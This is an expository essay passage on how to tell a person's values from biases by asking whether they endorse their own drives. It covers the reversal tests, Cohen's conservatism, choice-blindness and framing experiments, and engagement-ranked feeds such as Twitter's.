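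But adaptation isn't always a mistake. Nebel discusses an example from the philosopher Dale Dorsey. Erin spends years trying to become a dancer, fails, takes up painting, and manages to change her preferences to match. Dorsey thinks her new preference doesn't settle which life is better for her. He argues that the answer cannot depend on which life she is more likely to have.

Nebel replies that Dorsey's rule is too strict. The United States may have good reason to keep its customary measures just because it already uses them and switching would be expensive. The rule also requires people to judge their lives as though they had none of their present attachments, and Nebel doubts that a point of view so alien to someone should decide what is good for them. If Erin learned that she could succeed as a dancer after all, she would have some reason to keep painting, since she now thinks of herself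 as a painter. Nebel thinks this reason may be weak, and that she may have better reasons to return to dancing.

He is firmer about the wife. He thinks domination is inherently bad for people, so a preference for it is irrational however it arose. He may well be right, but his argument relies on what she prefers and not on her reflection, just as an adviser might reject cruelty because it is cruel. Anyone who sorts drives this way is no longer using the endorsement test.

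### Asking how the desire arose

In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), John Christman proposed asking the person about the process that gave them the desire. The desire is their own if they did not resist that process, or would not have resisted it had they been paying attention. Suppose the wife learns that her parents praised her whenever she gave way to her brothers and ignored her whenever she did well at school. If this makes her angry, we have a reason to doubt that her deference is her own. We could not have learned this by asking whether she likes being deferential.

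The question could also show that her deference is a value. A nun may obey her superiors as completely as the wife obeys her husband. But if she chose the convent at thirty, after a career and against her family's wishes, she can probably look back without resentment on how she came to want obedience.

An upbringing can also teach people to approve of how they were raised. The wife may say that her parents were right to raise her as they did, and that she would raise a daughter the same way. Christman anticipated this by requiring that nothing impair the person's reflection while they look back. But we must then decide whether the wife's upbringing impaired her reflection, and she is as poorly placed to judge this as she was to judge her deference.

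Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the wife has endorsed her deference, leaving a 51% probability that it is a value, and that 90% of people who endorse a value would also accept how they got it. If only half of those who endorse a bias would accept how they got it, her second yes raises the probability to 66%. If 85% of them would, it rises only to 53%. The second question is worth asking because it might help tell values from biases where the first did not, but we can't be sure that it will.

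A test that asks whether someone would have resisted the way she acquired a drive can also classify a value as a bias. A pianist may learn in middle age that her father made her practice by threatening to stop speaking to her. She may be appalled, and certain that she would have resisted if she had understood, but still love the piano. Calling her love of music a bias would add to the harm her father did.

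### Changing the question's direction

Bostrom and Ord propose a check that doesn't depend on whether the person approves of the drive or its history. They developed it for arguments about technology that would safely make people more intelligent. Many opponents think the overall results would be bad, for instance because cleverer people might get bored more easily or invent more dangerous weapons. Bostrom and Ord ask these opponents whether it would be good to make people less intelligent. Nearly all would presumably say no.

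Together, the two answers imply that human intelligence is at a local optimum, a level from which a small step in either direction makes things worse. Very few possible levels can be local optima, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present one were among them. The reversal test therefore requires anyone who rejects both changes to explain why the present level is so good. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

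There are several ways to answer the challenge:

- Evolution may have found the best value. This is plausible for the size of the heart relative to the body. It is less so for intelligence, since people no longer live as their ancestors did, and natural selection favors reproduction over happiness.
- The change may cost more than it is worth. If everyone were four inches taller, people would have to replace their clothes and alter their buildings for no obvious benefit.
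- The change may be too risky. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertain results can also be better than anyone expected, so the person has to explain why the possible losses outweigh the possible gains.
- A large change might turn someone into a different person, which could be bad for the person they were. Bostrom and Ord point out that growing up also changes people profoundly, and nobody thinks it is bad for children.

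Bostrom and Ord say that people can apply the test to their own decisions, so the teacher can take it too. He sees his daughter every other Sunday and has turned down her invitation to come to supper on Wednesdays as well. If she asks whether he would rather see her less often, he says no. He may have a reason for wanting this number of visits, such as a chess club that meets on Wednesdays. If he can't think of one, she may suspect that he would have refused any change.

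This is better evidence than his approval, because his attachment is visible in the second answer. If he turned down the suppers because he wanted more time alone, he would be pleased to see her less often. Someone who just dislikes change will refuse both offers, which is the pattern the test is meant to detect.

### The poisoned water

Someone who fails the reversal test might still point to the cost or risk of change. Bostrom and Ord address this objection in a second version, the double reversal test, which they introduce with a story about poison. We have added to the story a made-up scale on which average intelligence starts at 100.

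1. A poison enters the water supply and cannot be removed. It would lower intelligence to 95.
2. Doctors have a safe treatment that permanently adds 5, which would keep people at 100. Nearly everyone would want them to use it.
3. Years later the poison disappears by itself. The treatment still works, so intelligence will rise to 105.
4. People could stay at 100 by putting poison back into the water. Hardly anyone would want to do this.

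Anyone who accepts the treatment and refuses the poison has let intelligence rise from 100 to 105. The treatment would have had the same result if there had never been any poison, so they have a strong reason to approve of it in that case too. Someone who worries about drawbacks and risks already took them into account when they refused the poison.

The story works because "the status quo" can mean either the present level of intelligence or whatever happens if nobody does anything. People use the treatment to keep the first, and leave the water alone to keep the second. Someone attached to the status quo in both senses ends up at 105, which they had said would be worse.

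Similarly, suppose the teacher loses half of his Sundays with his daughter to her job, and he agrees to the Wednesday suppers to make up for it. A year later she changes jobs and they get those Sundays back. If he would strongly object to canceling the suppers, it seems he should have accepted them in the first place.

But by then he has been going to supper for a year. He has his own chair, and his grandson expects him. He may keep the suppers because they have become part of his life, which doesn't show that he was wrong to refuse them before that. Bostrom and Ord consider a similar possibility, that people in the story would have got used to the idea of the treatment, and think it would make too little difference to matter. That seems right for a change in everybody's intelligence. It is much less convincing for supper, since he may want to go mostly because he is used to it.

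Bostrom and Ord's tests were mainly for ethical judgments about consequences, where a person can't defend an opinion just by saying they like things as they are. But when we sort the teacher's drives, we are trying to find out what he likes. Clarke (2016) argues on other grounds that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that they overlooked one way to answer its challenge.

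### Keeping what already exists

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a kind of attachment that would make people refuse change in both directions. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) describes it as a bias toward keeping what has value, even when we could replace it with something more valuable. Some things deserve this bias because of what they are, and others because of their relation to a particular person. Cohen also says, more briefly, that people must accept some things as given.

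*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates the first idea with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo could have made a more beautiful statue of Eve, but only by destroying *David* and reusing its unique material. Cohen's view implies that Michelangelo should leave *David* alone. If we cared only about the amount of beauty in the world, we would treat the statue as a container for beauty and discard it when we could have a better one.

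To illustrate the second idea, they describe a family with an old, arthritic dog called Jessie. A friend offers the family Sally, a puppy who would be friendlier and could play with the children. If the family put Jessie down to make room for Sally, they would get a better pet but fail to value the one they had. Likewise, a bride may keep her wedding dress even though a shop could sell her a finer one.

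The teacher could say the same about his house. He may want to keep it because he brought up his children there, without believing that it is better than the flat or that he would choose it if he were looking for a home today. His attachment would then be a value, and his daughter would be wrong to treat his refusal as a failure to compare the two homes properly.

Nebel uses Cohen's principle to answer the reversal test. Someone who opposes both higher and lower intelligence may think that either change would damage ways of life that people now have and value, in which case it is no coincidence that both changes seem worse. That damage is a reason to keep things as they are, although other reasons may outweigh it. Cohen believed that the reversal test didn't apply to his view, since Bostrom and Ord were discussing consequences and he was not. Nebel thinks the test does apply and that Cohen's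 view can often pass it, because a world in which people rightly preserve what they value may be better for that reason.

Testing consistency doesn't distinguish a person who values what they have from a person with a bias toward it, because both will refuse to move in either direction. The test can still expose someone who gives a false reason, such as a man who says he wants more time alone, but it can't classify someone who openly says he wants to keep what he has.

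### How far the defense reaches

Cohen's principle protects things worth keeping, so it applies to some attachments better than others. It is hard to see what the electricity customers would have cherished about their power cuts. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road, replacing the signs and every driver's memories without expense or harm to anyone. Many people would see no reason to keep driving on the left just because Britain does now.

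Pugh and colleagues also question whether existence is what matters. In a variation on their example, Michelangelo carves Eve from leftover material without harming *David*. Later that day, he has a better idea that would require destroying Eve. Destroying Eve seems much less objectionable than destroying *David*, although both exist. They suggest that we value *David* largely for its history and for what it has meant to people. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) likewise argues that historical significance can explain many of Cohen's cases.

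If this is right, we can tell some attachments apart, because one that depends on a shared history should start weak and grow over the years. The students refused to give up their mugs within minutes, before they had much history with them. The teacher's forty years are more like the history of *David*. It would help to know whether he also refuses to replace a kettle he bought last week and has never liked.

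Cohen's principle may not settle the matter in the teacher's favor, as a defender of the endorsement test might hope. People believe the principle mainly because examples like *David* and Jessie seem convincing, and the people who find them convincing may have status quo bias. The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* makes this objection, describing the principle as a direct theoretical expression of the bias. If the objection is right, the circularity in the case of the man and his house also affects philosophers' reflection on whether such attachments are reasonable.

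The objection doesn't show that the principle is false. If parents would refuse to exchange their child for a more gifted one, an opponent could also call their attachment a preference for the status quo, but few people would want to cure them of it. Nebel gives the example of the biblical Job, who loses his children and later has ten more. We would think less of Job if he regarded the new children as full repayment.

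Cohen also leaves open how much such attachments should count when they conflict with other considerations. In a passage quoted in *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007), he asks readers not to expect an answer from him. But according to Pugh and colleagues, he held that justice always comes first. The deferential wife therefore can't use his principle to defend her subordination, though she could use it to defend the home and the friendships that came with it. Her approval covers all of these, so someone still has to separate the subordination from the rest.

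Nebel thinks attachment to the status quo is sometimes fully rational, but he ends by warning that people may use the conservative principle to rationalize keeping things as they are. The teacher's daughter should remember this when her father tells her that he isn't afraid of moving and only wants to honor the past.

### Evidence from outside the person's approval

The daughter can look for evidence that is less likely to have been shaped by her father's attachment, but each kind of evidence requires an assumption that she can't get from the evidence itself.

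| Evidence | What she might find | What she has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| A test of consistency | He refuses both more visits and fewer, and can't say why | He doesn't value the present arrangement for its own sake |
| The drive's causal history | He would have been just as attached to any other house | A drive that depends on accidents of this kind is a bias |
| People who lack the drive | Others of his age who are looking for a home prefer the flat | They want what he wants, apart from the attachment |
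| Experience of life without it | He spends a winter in the flat and wants to stay | The winter taught him something and did not just create a new attachment |

Causal history is useful here because it is a fact whether or not the teacher approves of it. The mug experiment is informative because chance decided who got what. If the teacher had spent forty years in the flat, he would probably now be refusing to leave it. But if he had met someone else at twenty-five, he would probably have loved her instead of his wife, and this doesn't make his love for his wife a bias. Nebel makes the more general point that how a practice began doesn't by itself show whether people have a reason to continue it.

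The same goes for histories that seem to support a drive. In *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, Janhonen suggests that an inborn preference for the familiar probably has some lasting adaptive value. It may well have kept people from eating strange berries. But Bostrom and Ord note that a taste for sugar was useful when food was scarce and is harmful now that chocolate is always within reach. To learn from a drive's origin, we have to know whether the process that produced it was good at finding what the person wants, and whether it still is.

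People without the father's attachment to his home can show his daughter how it compares with the flat in other respects. If nearly all of them would choose the flat, his preference probably doesn't come from the light or the size of the kitchen. But they can't tell her whether his forty years in his home make the stairs worth putting up with, because they haven't lived those years. Similarly, a stranger would choose the puppy over Jessie because they have no history with Jessie. Women who have never deferred to anyone may see at once what the wife has given up, but some may also be too attached to their own independence to see anything good in her marriage.

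Trying the alternative gives the most direct evidence, because the teacher no longer has to compare forty years of memories with a drawing. It could also reveal sour grapes. If the wife takes a job for six months and loves it, her earlier lack of interest was a poor guide to what she would enjoy. Walsh argues for seeing autonomy as something that develops over time and into the future, which also makes room for deference. On such a view, what the wife says today would matter, and so would whether she can still change her mind and act on it.

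But people also adapt to what they try. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* gives the example of coffee, which some countries once banned and people later accepted. Those who objected at first may have had a bias against novelty, or those who accepted it later may just have got used to it. The electricity customers had plenty of experience of their own service, and most preferred it. If the teacher spends five years in the flat and then endorses it, his daughter will be in the same position as when he endorsed the house.

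She could reduce this problem by letting him keep the house while he tries the flat for the winter, then having him spend the spring at home before he decides. He would then know both places, and his attachment to the house would have had time to recover. If he still chose the flat, she could be fairly confident in his choice, because he would be deciding against the drive she was worried about. If he chose the house, she would know he wasn't refusing the flat out of ignorance, but she would still have to judge whether he valued the house or only found it hard to leave.

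The wife would have more trouble arranging such a trial. She would need money of her own and somewhere to live, and her husband might object. She would also have to want to find out, and someone who has learned to see her own preferences as unimportant may not think the question is worth spending six months on.

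## Swapped answers and reordered dilemmas: how wording shapes endorsement

The retired teacher's daughter asked whether he was glad to be so attached to his house. She could have asked whether he would get rid of the attachment if he could, or whether it was a mistake, and his answers might have conflicted. Anyone who runs the endorsement test has to choose how to word the question and when in the conversation to ask it. These choices can produce a framing effect, a change in someone's answer caused only by the wording or order of the questions. If such effects are large, whoever writes the question partly determines which drives count as values.

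Experiments in Sweden raise a more basic doubt, because many participants did not notice when someone replaced their answer with the opposite one.

### Explaining a choice of the wrong photograph

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each. After some of the choices, the experimenter slid the photograph across the table and asked the person why they had picked it. For three of the pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the face they had turned down.

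People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Including swaps that people said only afterward they had suspected, the figure was at most 26%. People did somewhat better when they could look for as long as they liked, but how similar the two faces were made no difference. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

Three raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones followed a swap. On average, people explained choices they had not made with as much feeling, detail and confidence as choices they had made. Some gave reasons that could only apply to the swapped-in photograph, such as liking a woman's dark hair after choosing a blonde. Others had not noticed the swap but still gave reasons that came from their original choice, such as praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn face.

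### Arguing for the opposite opinion

People may not care much which of two strangers is prettier, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried a similar trick with moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as large-scale government monitoring of email to fight crime and terrorism.

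The statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When people folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and came off, exposing a new set of statements, some with their meanings reversed. The ratings stayed in place, so someone who had given a 2 to forbidding surveillance now seemed to have given a 2 to permitting it. The experimenter then asked each person to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which now had the opposite meaning.

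Participants corrected 34% of the reversed principles and 49% of the reversed issues on the spot, usually by saying they must have misread the question. Counting those who said later that something had felt wrong raises the figures to 44% and 50%. Altogether, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. Raters who did not know the original answers judged that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally against their earlier opinion at least once.

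People noticed a reversed answer more often when they had strongly agreed or disagreed with that statement. But they still missed almost a third of the reversals when their original answer was at the very end of the scale, and those who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing than anyone else.

Some people may have noticed that their answers had been reversed but been too polite to object. Hall and colleagues tried to prevent this by promising not to judge anyone's opinions, and people could easily correct an answer by saying they had misread the question. But the experimenter also summed up each reversed answer with a question such as "so you do agree that", which may have made it harder to disagree. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives some evidence that people notice swaps without objecting. Wu asked 50 people online to choose the better of two chatbot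 replies and then explain their choice, and they seemed to miss 91% of 200 swaps. Yet nine people who had not objected to any swap described the trick when he questioned them at the end.

### Whether the false answer lasts

In some experiments, accepting a false answer affected what people said later. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, 54 volunteers watched a film of a kidnapping and answered questions about it. The experimenters secretly altered some of the answers, discussed the answers with the volunteers, and then gave the volunteers a second questionnaire. Most volunteers who had accepted an altered answer later moved toward it, while few changed their unaltered answers. Wu cites earlier studies in which swapping photographs affected people's next choices and reversing their stated political opinions changed how they intended to vote.

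Some of these changes may be short-lived. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that earlier researchers had found greater liking for the swapped option only seconds after the choice. But explaining the trick may not undo its effect. In one experiment in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, people made what was really a random choice between two faces they liked equally. They then rated the chosen face higher, even after learning that the choice had been random.

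Someone who defends a false answer may still remember their original one. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, the experimenters showed people altered versions of their own sympathy ratings. Most could still give a rating consistent with the original, and those who had missed the alteration remembered their original ratings as well as those who had caught it.

### What the reasons are worth

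These experiments show that a fluent and sincere explanation is weak evidence of why someone made a choice. If a helper writes down the wrong answer and reads it back, a thoughtful defense of it doesn't confirm that the person gave that answer. People may also make up some of the reasons they give for their real choices, since raters could not tell those explanations from defenses of swapped answers. But a reason someone thinks of afterward can still be a good one, and they may be glad to act on it from then on.

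What choice blindness shows about the attitude behind an answer is less clear. Hall and colleagues resist the conclusion that anyone who accepts a reversal never had a real opinion, because it would mean that about half of Swedes had no opinion on the most prominent moral issues of the day. They also doubt that the rating scale explains the accepted reversals, since people argued convincingly for the reversed positions. They suggest that being ready to see the other side may be a sensible response to difficult questions.

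People also had a good reason to trust the page, since a rating in their own handwriting is usually reliable evidence of what they thought a few minutes ago, and often better evidence than their memory. When they accepted the rating, they may have been relying on the written record more than expressing their opinion of surveillance.

None of these experiments asked anyone to endorse or disown a drive. An addict who has fought his craving for years would presumably notice if someone changed his answers on a form to show that he was delighted with it. Someone who is mildly pleased with her ambition might not notice a similar change, so we should be slower to rely on approval like hers.

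### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether people who think about moral questions for a living have steadier opinions about them. They gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of dilemmas in different orders. In one dilemma, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone pushes a hiker in front of it. In another, someone can save the five by flipping a switch that sends the boxcar onto a side track, where it will kill one person.

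Of the philosophers who read about the push first, 73% rated the two actions as morally equivalent, compared with 54% of those who read about the switch first. Later in the survey, they considered the doctrine of the double effect, which holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. The doctrine offers a reason to judge the push more harshly than the switch. Philosophers who had read about the switch first were more likely to endorse the doctrine (62%, against 46% of the others). They seem to have adjusted their principle to fit the judgments they had just made.

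The philosophers might have answered carelessly or had no settled views about these cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, examined both possibilities with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They asked half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants typically spent 98 seconds on the first dilemma, while the other half spent 49.

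Each participant rated the switch and one other action, either the push or pulling a lever to drop a person through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path. The ratings ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In the table, the effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary.

| Action | Average rating when it came first | Average rating when it came second | Effect size |
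|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing the hiker | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Dropping someone through the trapdoor | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Flipping the switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

The order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. Among people encouraged to reflect, 39% rated their two actions as equivalent, compared with 54% of the others. But encouragement to reflect did not reduce the effect of order, and neither did philosophers' expertise in these very problems or already having an opinion about them that they considered stable. Among philosophy professors who specialized in ethics, 26% rated the two actions as equivalent when the switch came first and 56% when it came second.

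Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between a program that would certainly save some of the people in danger and a gamble that would save either all of them or none. When the options described how many people would be saved, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble. When equivalent options described how many would die, 79% did. Someone who took "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200 might reasonably treat the two descriptions differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation, partly because philosophers familiar with this kind of problem should have known that the numbers were exact.

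The effect on principles was less consistent. This time, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of the double effect when the switch came first and 62% when it came second, so the large difference from 2012 did not reappear. But the action they read about did affect their opinion of another principle. Among those who read about the trapdoor, 32% said that harming one person to help several is morally better if the harm is done face to face, compared with 22% of those who read about the push. The experiments therefore give good evidence that order affects judgments about cases, and weaker evidence that it affects the principles people endorse.

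### How far these results extend

Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, point out that in the 2012 study, reading about the push first changed the average rating of the switch by only about half a point on the seven-point scale, much less than a shift from approval to condemnation. They also warn against generalizing from dilemmas about runaway vehicles to everyday moral life, and list several competing explanations for the order effect.

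Some experiments have found no order effect. In *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, people answered an unrelated question between the two dilemmas, and the order made no detectable difference. In *Sacrificing objects instead of persons* (2025), order affected people's judgments even when the dilemmas stirred little emotion. But when the dilemmas involved sacrificing an object instead of a person, the effect either disappeared or became equally strong in both directions.

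Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, gave moral philosophers and laypeople five dilemmas with different kinds of framing. Overall, the framing affected both groups, and the difference between them was too small to distinguish from chance. On individual dilemmas, it sometimes affected philosophers less. For example, laypeople were more willing to let a man divert a shark if the question mentioned the five swimmers he would save than if it mentioned the fisherman he would kill, while philosophers showed no clear difference. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that nobody can predict without experiments where expertise will help.

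A person using the endorsement test therefore can't assume that intelligence, training or a minute's thought will protect them from the effects of wording. But some judgments are affected less than others. People's opinion of pushing the hiker changed much less than their opinion of the switch, perhaps because they felt surer about it. Wording could likewise change a person's views about some of their drives more than others.

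### Five questions about one drive

Suppose a competitive woman trains harder than anyone else in her rowing club, keeps score when she plays cards with her children, and lies awake after losing. We could ask her in at least five ways whether she endorses her competitiveness. The comparison below is our own, and its last column contains predictions, not experimental results. Agreement bias is the habit of saying yes to whatever someone asks.

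| Question | What it mainly measures | A yes suggests | What else may affect the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you want this? | Whether she feels the drive | a value | Agreement bias, and whether she has just won or lost |
| Do you want to want this? | A second-order desire | a value | Agreement bias, self-image and confusion about the question |
| Would you remove it if you could? | Whether she would give up a drive she has | a bias | Agreement bias, status quo attachment and worry about side effects |
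| Would you add it if you lacked it? | Whether she would choose it with no history of having it | a value | Agreement bias, status quo attachment and a poor idea of life without it |
| Is it a mistake? | Whether it fails some standard | a bias | Agreement bias and the word "mistake" |

The question "Do you want this?" is the easiest to understand but the least useful, because a person who says yes may only be reporting a drive, not endorsing it. A competitive person asked whether she wants to win will say yes because she is competitive, just as Frankfurt's unwilling addict could truthfully say that he wants the drug.

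"Do you want to want this?" is closer to the endorsement test, but few people are ever asked it. A mother who feels competitive when she plays cards with her six-year-old may instead answer a simpler question about what kind of person she would like to be. She may say yes if she admires athletes who hate to lose, or no if she thinks of herself as gentle. She could also want to feel competitive without wanting the feeling to decide how she plays, like a doctor who wants to feel a craving but not act on it.

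Suppose we ask a woman whether she would remove her competitiveness. She has rowed for twenty years and met her husband at a regatta, so she may worry about what else she would lose. If she says no, she may value the drive, or she may not want anyone tampering with her personality. We also make the choice harder by offering only complete removal, when she might gladly give up a third of her competitiveness.

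Asking whether she would add the drive if she lacked it reverses the starting point, as in the reversal test. She has to imagine a relaxed woman who rows for pleasure and decide whether that woman should become more like her. Answering no doesn't always show that the drive is a bias. Few people without children would take a pill to make them love a particular stranger's baby, but parents don't disown their love for their own child just because they wouldn't have chosen it in advance.

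The answers to these two questions are more informative together. She probably values the drive if she would keep it and would add it, and probably disowns it if she would remove it and would not add it. If she would neither remove it nor add it, that suggests she is attached to whatever she has, or that the drive's worth depends on her history with it. If she says she would remove it and also says she would add it, that suggests she tends to say yes to most questions or was not paying attention.

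"Is it a mistake?" asks what a person believes about a drive rather than whether she wants to have it, and it doesn't specify what would make the drive mistaken. A competitive mother could say yes because her competitiveness keeps her awake, because a magazine told her that good mothers let their children win, or because people don't usually ask this about things they approve of. The word "mistake" also fits a student's misreading of a pair of gambles better than a temperament the mother has had since childhood, which isn't something she did by accident.

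Knowing that a word is misleading may not prevent its effect. Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* quotes a study in which professional philosophers were better than psychology students at setting aside a word's usual associations when they didn't apply, but just as susceptible to a related bias in how they understood what they read.

The order of the five questions could matter too. In *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, Leloup, Meert and Samson (2018) asked people how wrong an action was and how much punishment it deserved. The order of the two questions affected judgments about punishment but not wrongness, probably because the question about punishment was more ambiguous. If the same is true of drives, someone who has just answered "Is it a mistake?" may use that answer to interpret "Do you want to want this?"

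### Remedies and their limits

The usual remedy for agreement bias is to ask the question in both directions. Suppose we ask 100 people about their competitiveness, and 20 of them say yes to anything. Of the other 80, 48 want to keep it and 32 want to lose it. If we ask "Are you glad to be competitive?", 68 people say yes. If we ask "Would you rather not be competitive?", 52 say yes. A majority says yes to each question, even though the two answers support opposite conclusions.

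If we ask everyone both questions, we can identify the 20 because they agree with both, and the other 80 split 60% to 40%. We still don't know what the 20 think. It is also hard to write two questions that differ only in direction. Being glad to have a drive is not quite the opposite of preferring to be without it, since a person might feel neither.

Randomizing the order helps a researcher who wants a group average. In the 2015 study, the average rating for flipping the switch was 3.7 across both orders, halfway between the averages for each. But each participant saw only one order, so the researcher can't tell how a particular person would have answered in the other. Someone trying to help the competitive woman could vary the order over several occasions, although she may remember her earlier answers and repeat them to seem consistent.

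Waiting 15 seconds did not help the philosophers. Waiting a few weeks is more promising, because the person will be in a different mood and will probably have forgotten the exact wording. But if she spent ten minutes of the first interview defending a hasty answer, she may come to the second believing it, as people did with the altered answers about the kidnapping. It would be safer to record her first answer without asking her to justify it, and not to remind her of it before asking again.

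We could also let her hear the best case for her competitiveness and the best case against it. This reduces the risk that she agrees only because nobody has mentioned an objection. The order would still matter, since Leloup and colleagues found in another experiment that people judging an action gave more weight to whatever they had learned last. She could instead read both cases and go back and forth between them, but a skillful writer on one side could do more to change her mind than any choice of wording.

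Wu suggests asking people how confident they are, checking their comparisons for consistency, or having them state their criteria before they choose. Stating criteria first directly addresses reasons that people invent afterward. The woman might write down that she cares most about her sleep and her children's enjoyment, and only then say whether she would keep the drive. She could still pick criteria that favor the answer she already has in mind. Confidence in the particular answer is useful, but people who felt they had strong convictions in general were no better at noticing the reversals in the park.

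We should record the spread of the answers as well as the most common one. A helper learns more from "she would keep it under nine wordings out of twelve" than from "she endorses it", particularly if the three exceptions all mention her children. But the count depends on which wordings we include. If we add six questions that contain the word "mistake", her support for the drive may seem to fall even though she hasn't changed her mind.

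### Stable answers and unstable ones

If the woman endorsed her competitiveness under every wording and in every order for a year, we would know that the wording had little to do with her answer, but she could still be wrong. She might believe that her competitiveness won her a promotion, when her manager promoted her in spite of it. The remedies would reveal this only if one of them happened to supply the missing fact. Similarly, Huckleberry Finn might have said on the raft that helping Jim was wrong, no matter how anyone worded the question.

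Her assurance that she has always felt this way is weaker evidence than a year of records. The order of the dilemmas affected the philosophers who reported stable opinions about them no less than it affected the others, so people can be mistaken about how stable their opinions are.

If her answers vary, there may still be a settled fact about what she wants. She may have taken "competitive" to mean hard-working in one question and a bad loser in another. If so, she will probably answer more consistently once we explain what we mean. She may have been exhausted one of the times we asked, or have learned something in between. Or the answers may not conflict, since she can consistently refuse both to remove a drive she has and to add one she lacks.

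If the variation remains after we have dealt with these possibilities, we have better reason to think there is no settled fact. We could show her all of her answers side by side and ask which comes closest to what she thinks. If she can't choose, or chooses differently whenever we rearrange the list, she probably has no overall view of the drive. If she does choose, we can't easily tell whether she recognized her view or formed it on the spot, but if her choice stays the same a month later under new wordings, a helper can reasonably act on it.

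Comparing the drive with others also helps. If she wavers over everything, including whether she wants her children to be safe, the questionnaire is probably flawed. If she wavers only over her competitiveness, the drive may be too broad for a single verdict. We could then ask about smaller parts of it, and she might say under every wording that she wants to keep training hard and to stop lying awake over a card game.

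## Feeds and chat assistants that try to follow what users endorse

A social media feed or chat assistant has to show or say something immediately, many times a day, so it can't ask each user a dozen wordings of a question. Its designers can base its choices on what users do, what they say they want, or a prediction of what they would say after thinking about it.

Suppose a woman and her brother support opposing political parties. On the bus home she reads posts that mock his party and replies to many of them, and when he phones that evening she is short with him. The next day she asks a chat assistant to write him an apology. A feed that chooses posts based on what she reads and replies to will show her more mockery. Whether these products serve her depends on whether she endorses her taste for mockery, and on whether she would be glad to have left the apology to a machine.

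### What Twitter showed people and what they wanted to see

Twitter, now called X, let people read either the newest posts from the accounts they followed or a feed the company ranked by predicted engagement. In April 2023, the ranking combined predictions about ten kinds of behavior, such as replying to a post or staying on it for at least two minutes. Like the economist's definition of preference, this ranking treats people's choices as evidence of what they want, so a reply written in anger counts in a post's favor.

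In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one for 806 American users that February. A browser extension collected the first ten posts from each person's ranked feed, hiding them during collection. The researchers also fetched the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then read all the posts in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see posts like it when they used Twitter.

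The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the newest-first feed, in standard deviations.

| What participants reported | Difference in the ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political posts | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, political posts | +0.37 |
| Hostility toward a political opponent | +0.24 |
| The reader's opinion of their own opponents after reading | −0.17 |
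| Wish to see posts like it, all posts | +0.06 |
| Wish to see posts like it, political posts | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. But people wanted the political posts in that feed less than the ones they would have seen without ranking. The difference is modest, but it suggests that some of what holds people's attention is not what they would ask for.

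Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by people's answers. They gave each post 1 point for a yes, 0 for indifference and −1 for a no, and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty posts each person had rated. Compared with the engagement ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less partisan content.

However, the feed became less partisan almost entirely by dropping posts from the reader's political opponents. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Suppose three of ten posts in the woman's ranked feed attack her brother's party, two attack hers, and five attack nobody. If she says no to the two that attack hers, the new feed might contain three that attack his party and seven that attack nobody. Hostile posts fall from five to three, but all three attack his party.

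An earlier study of Facebook by Amanda Agan and others found the opposite for groups defined by race or religion, where ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own group. Milli and colleagues suggest that favoring one's own political side may be partly a deliberate preference. If so, the endorsement test would count it as a value. But party loyalty may also influence the answers people give about posts, as the retired teacher's attachment to his house influenced his thinking about it.

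Milli and colleagues also tried using hostility toward opponents to break ties between posts that a reader had rated equally. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side. The result may well be a better feed, but the researchers chose the rule, and the readers had not asked for it. The simulation also had only about twenty posts per person, half of which the engagement ranking had selected. People might have welcomed civil posts from their opponents if the pool had contained more of them.

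### Wanting a post and endorsing the drive to read it

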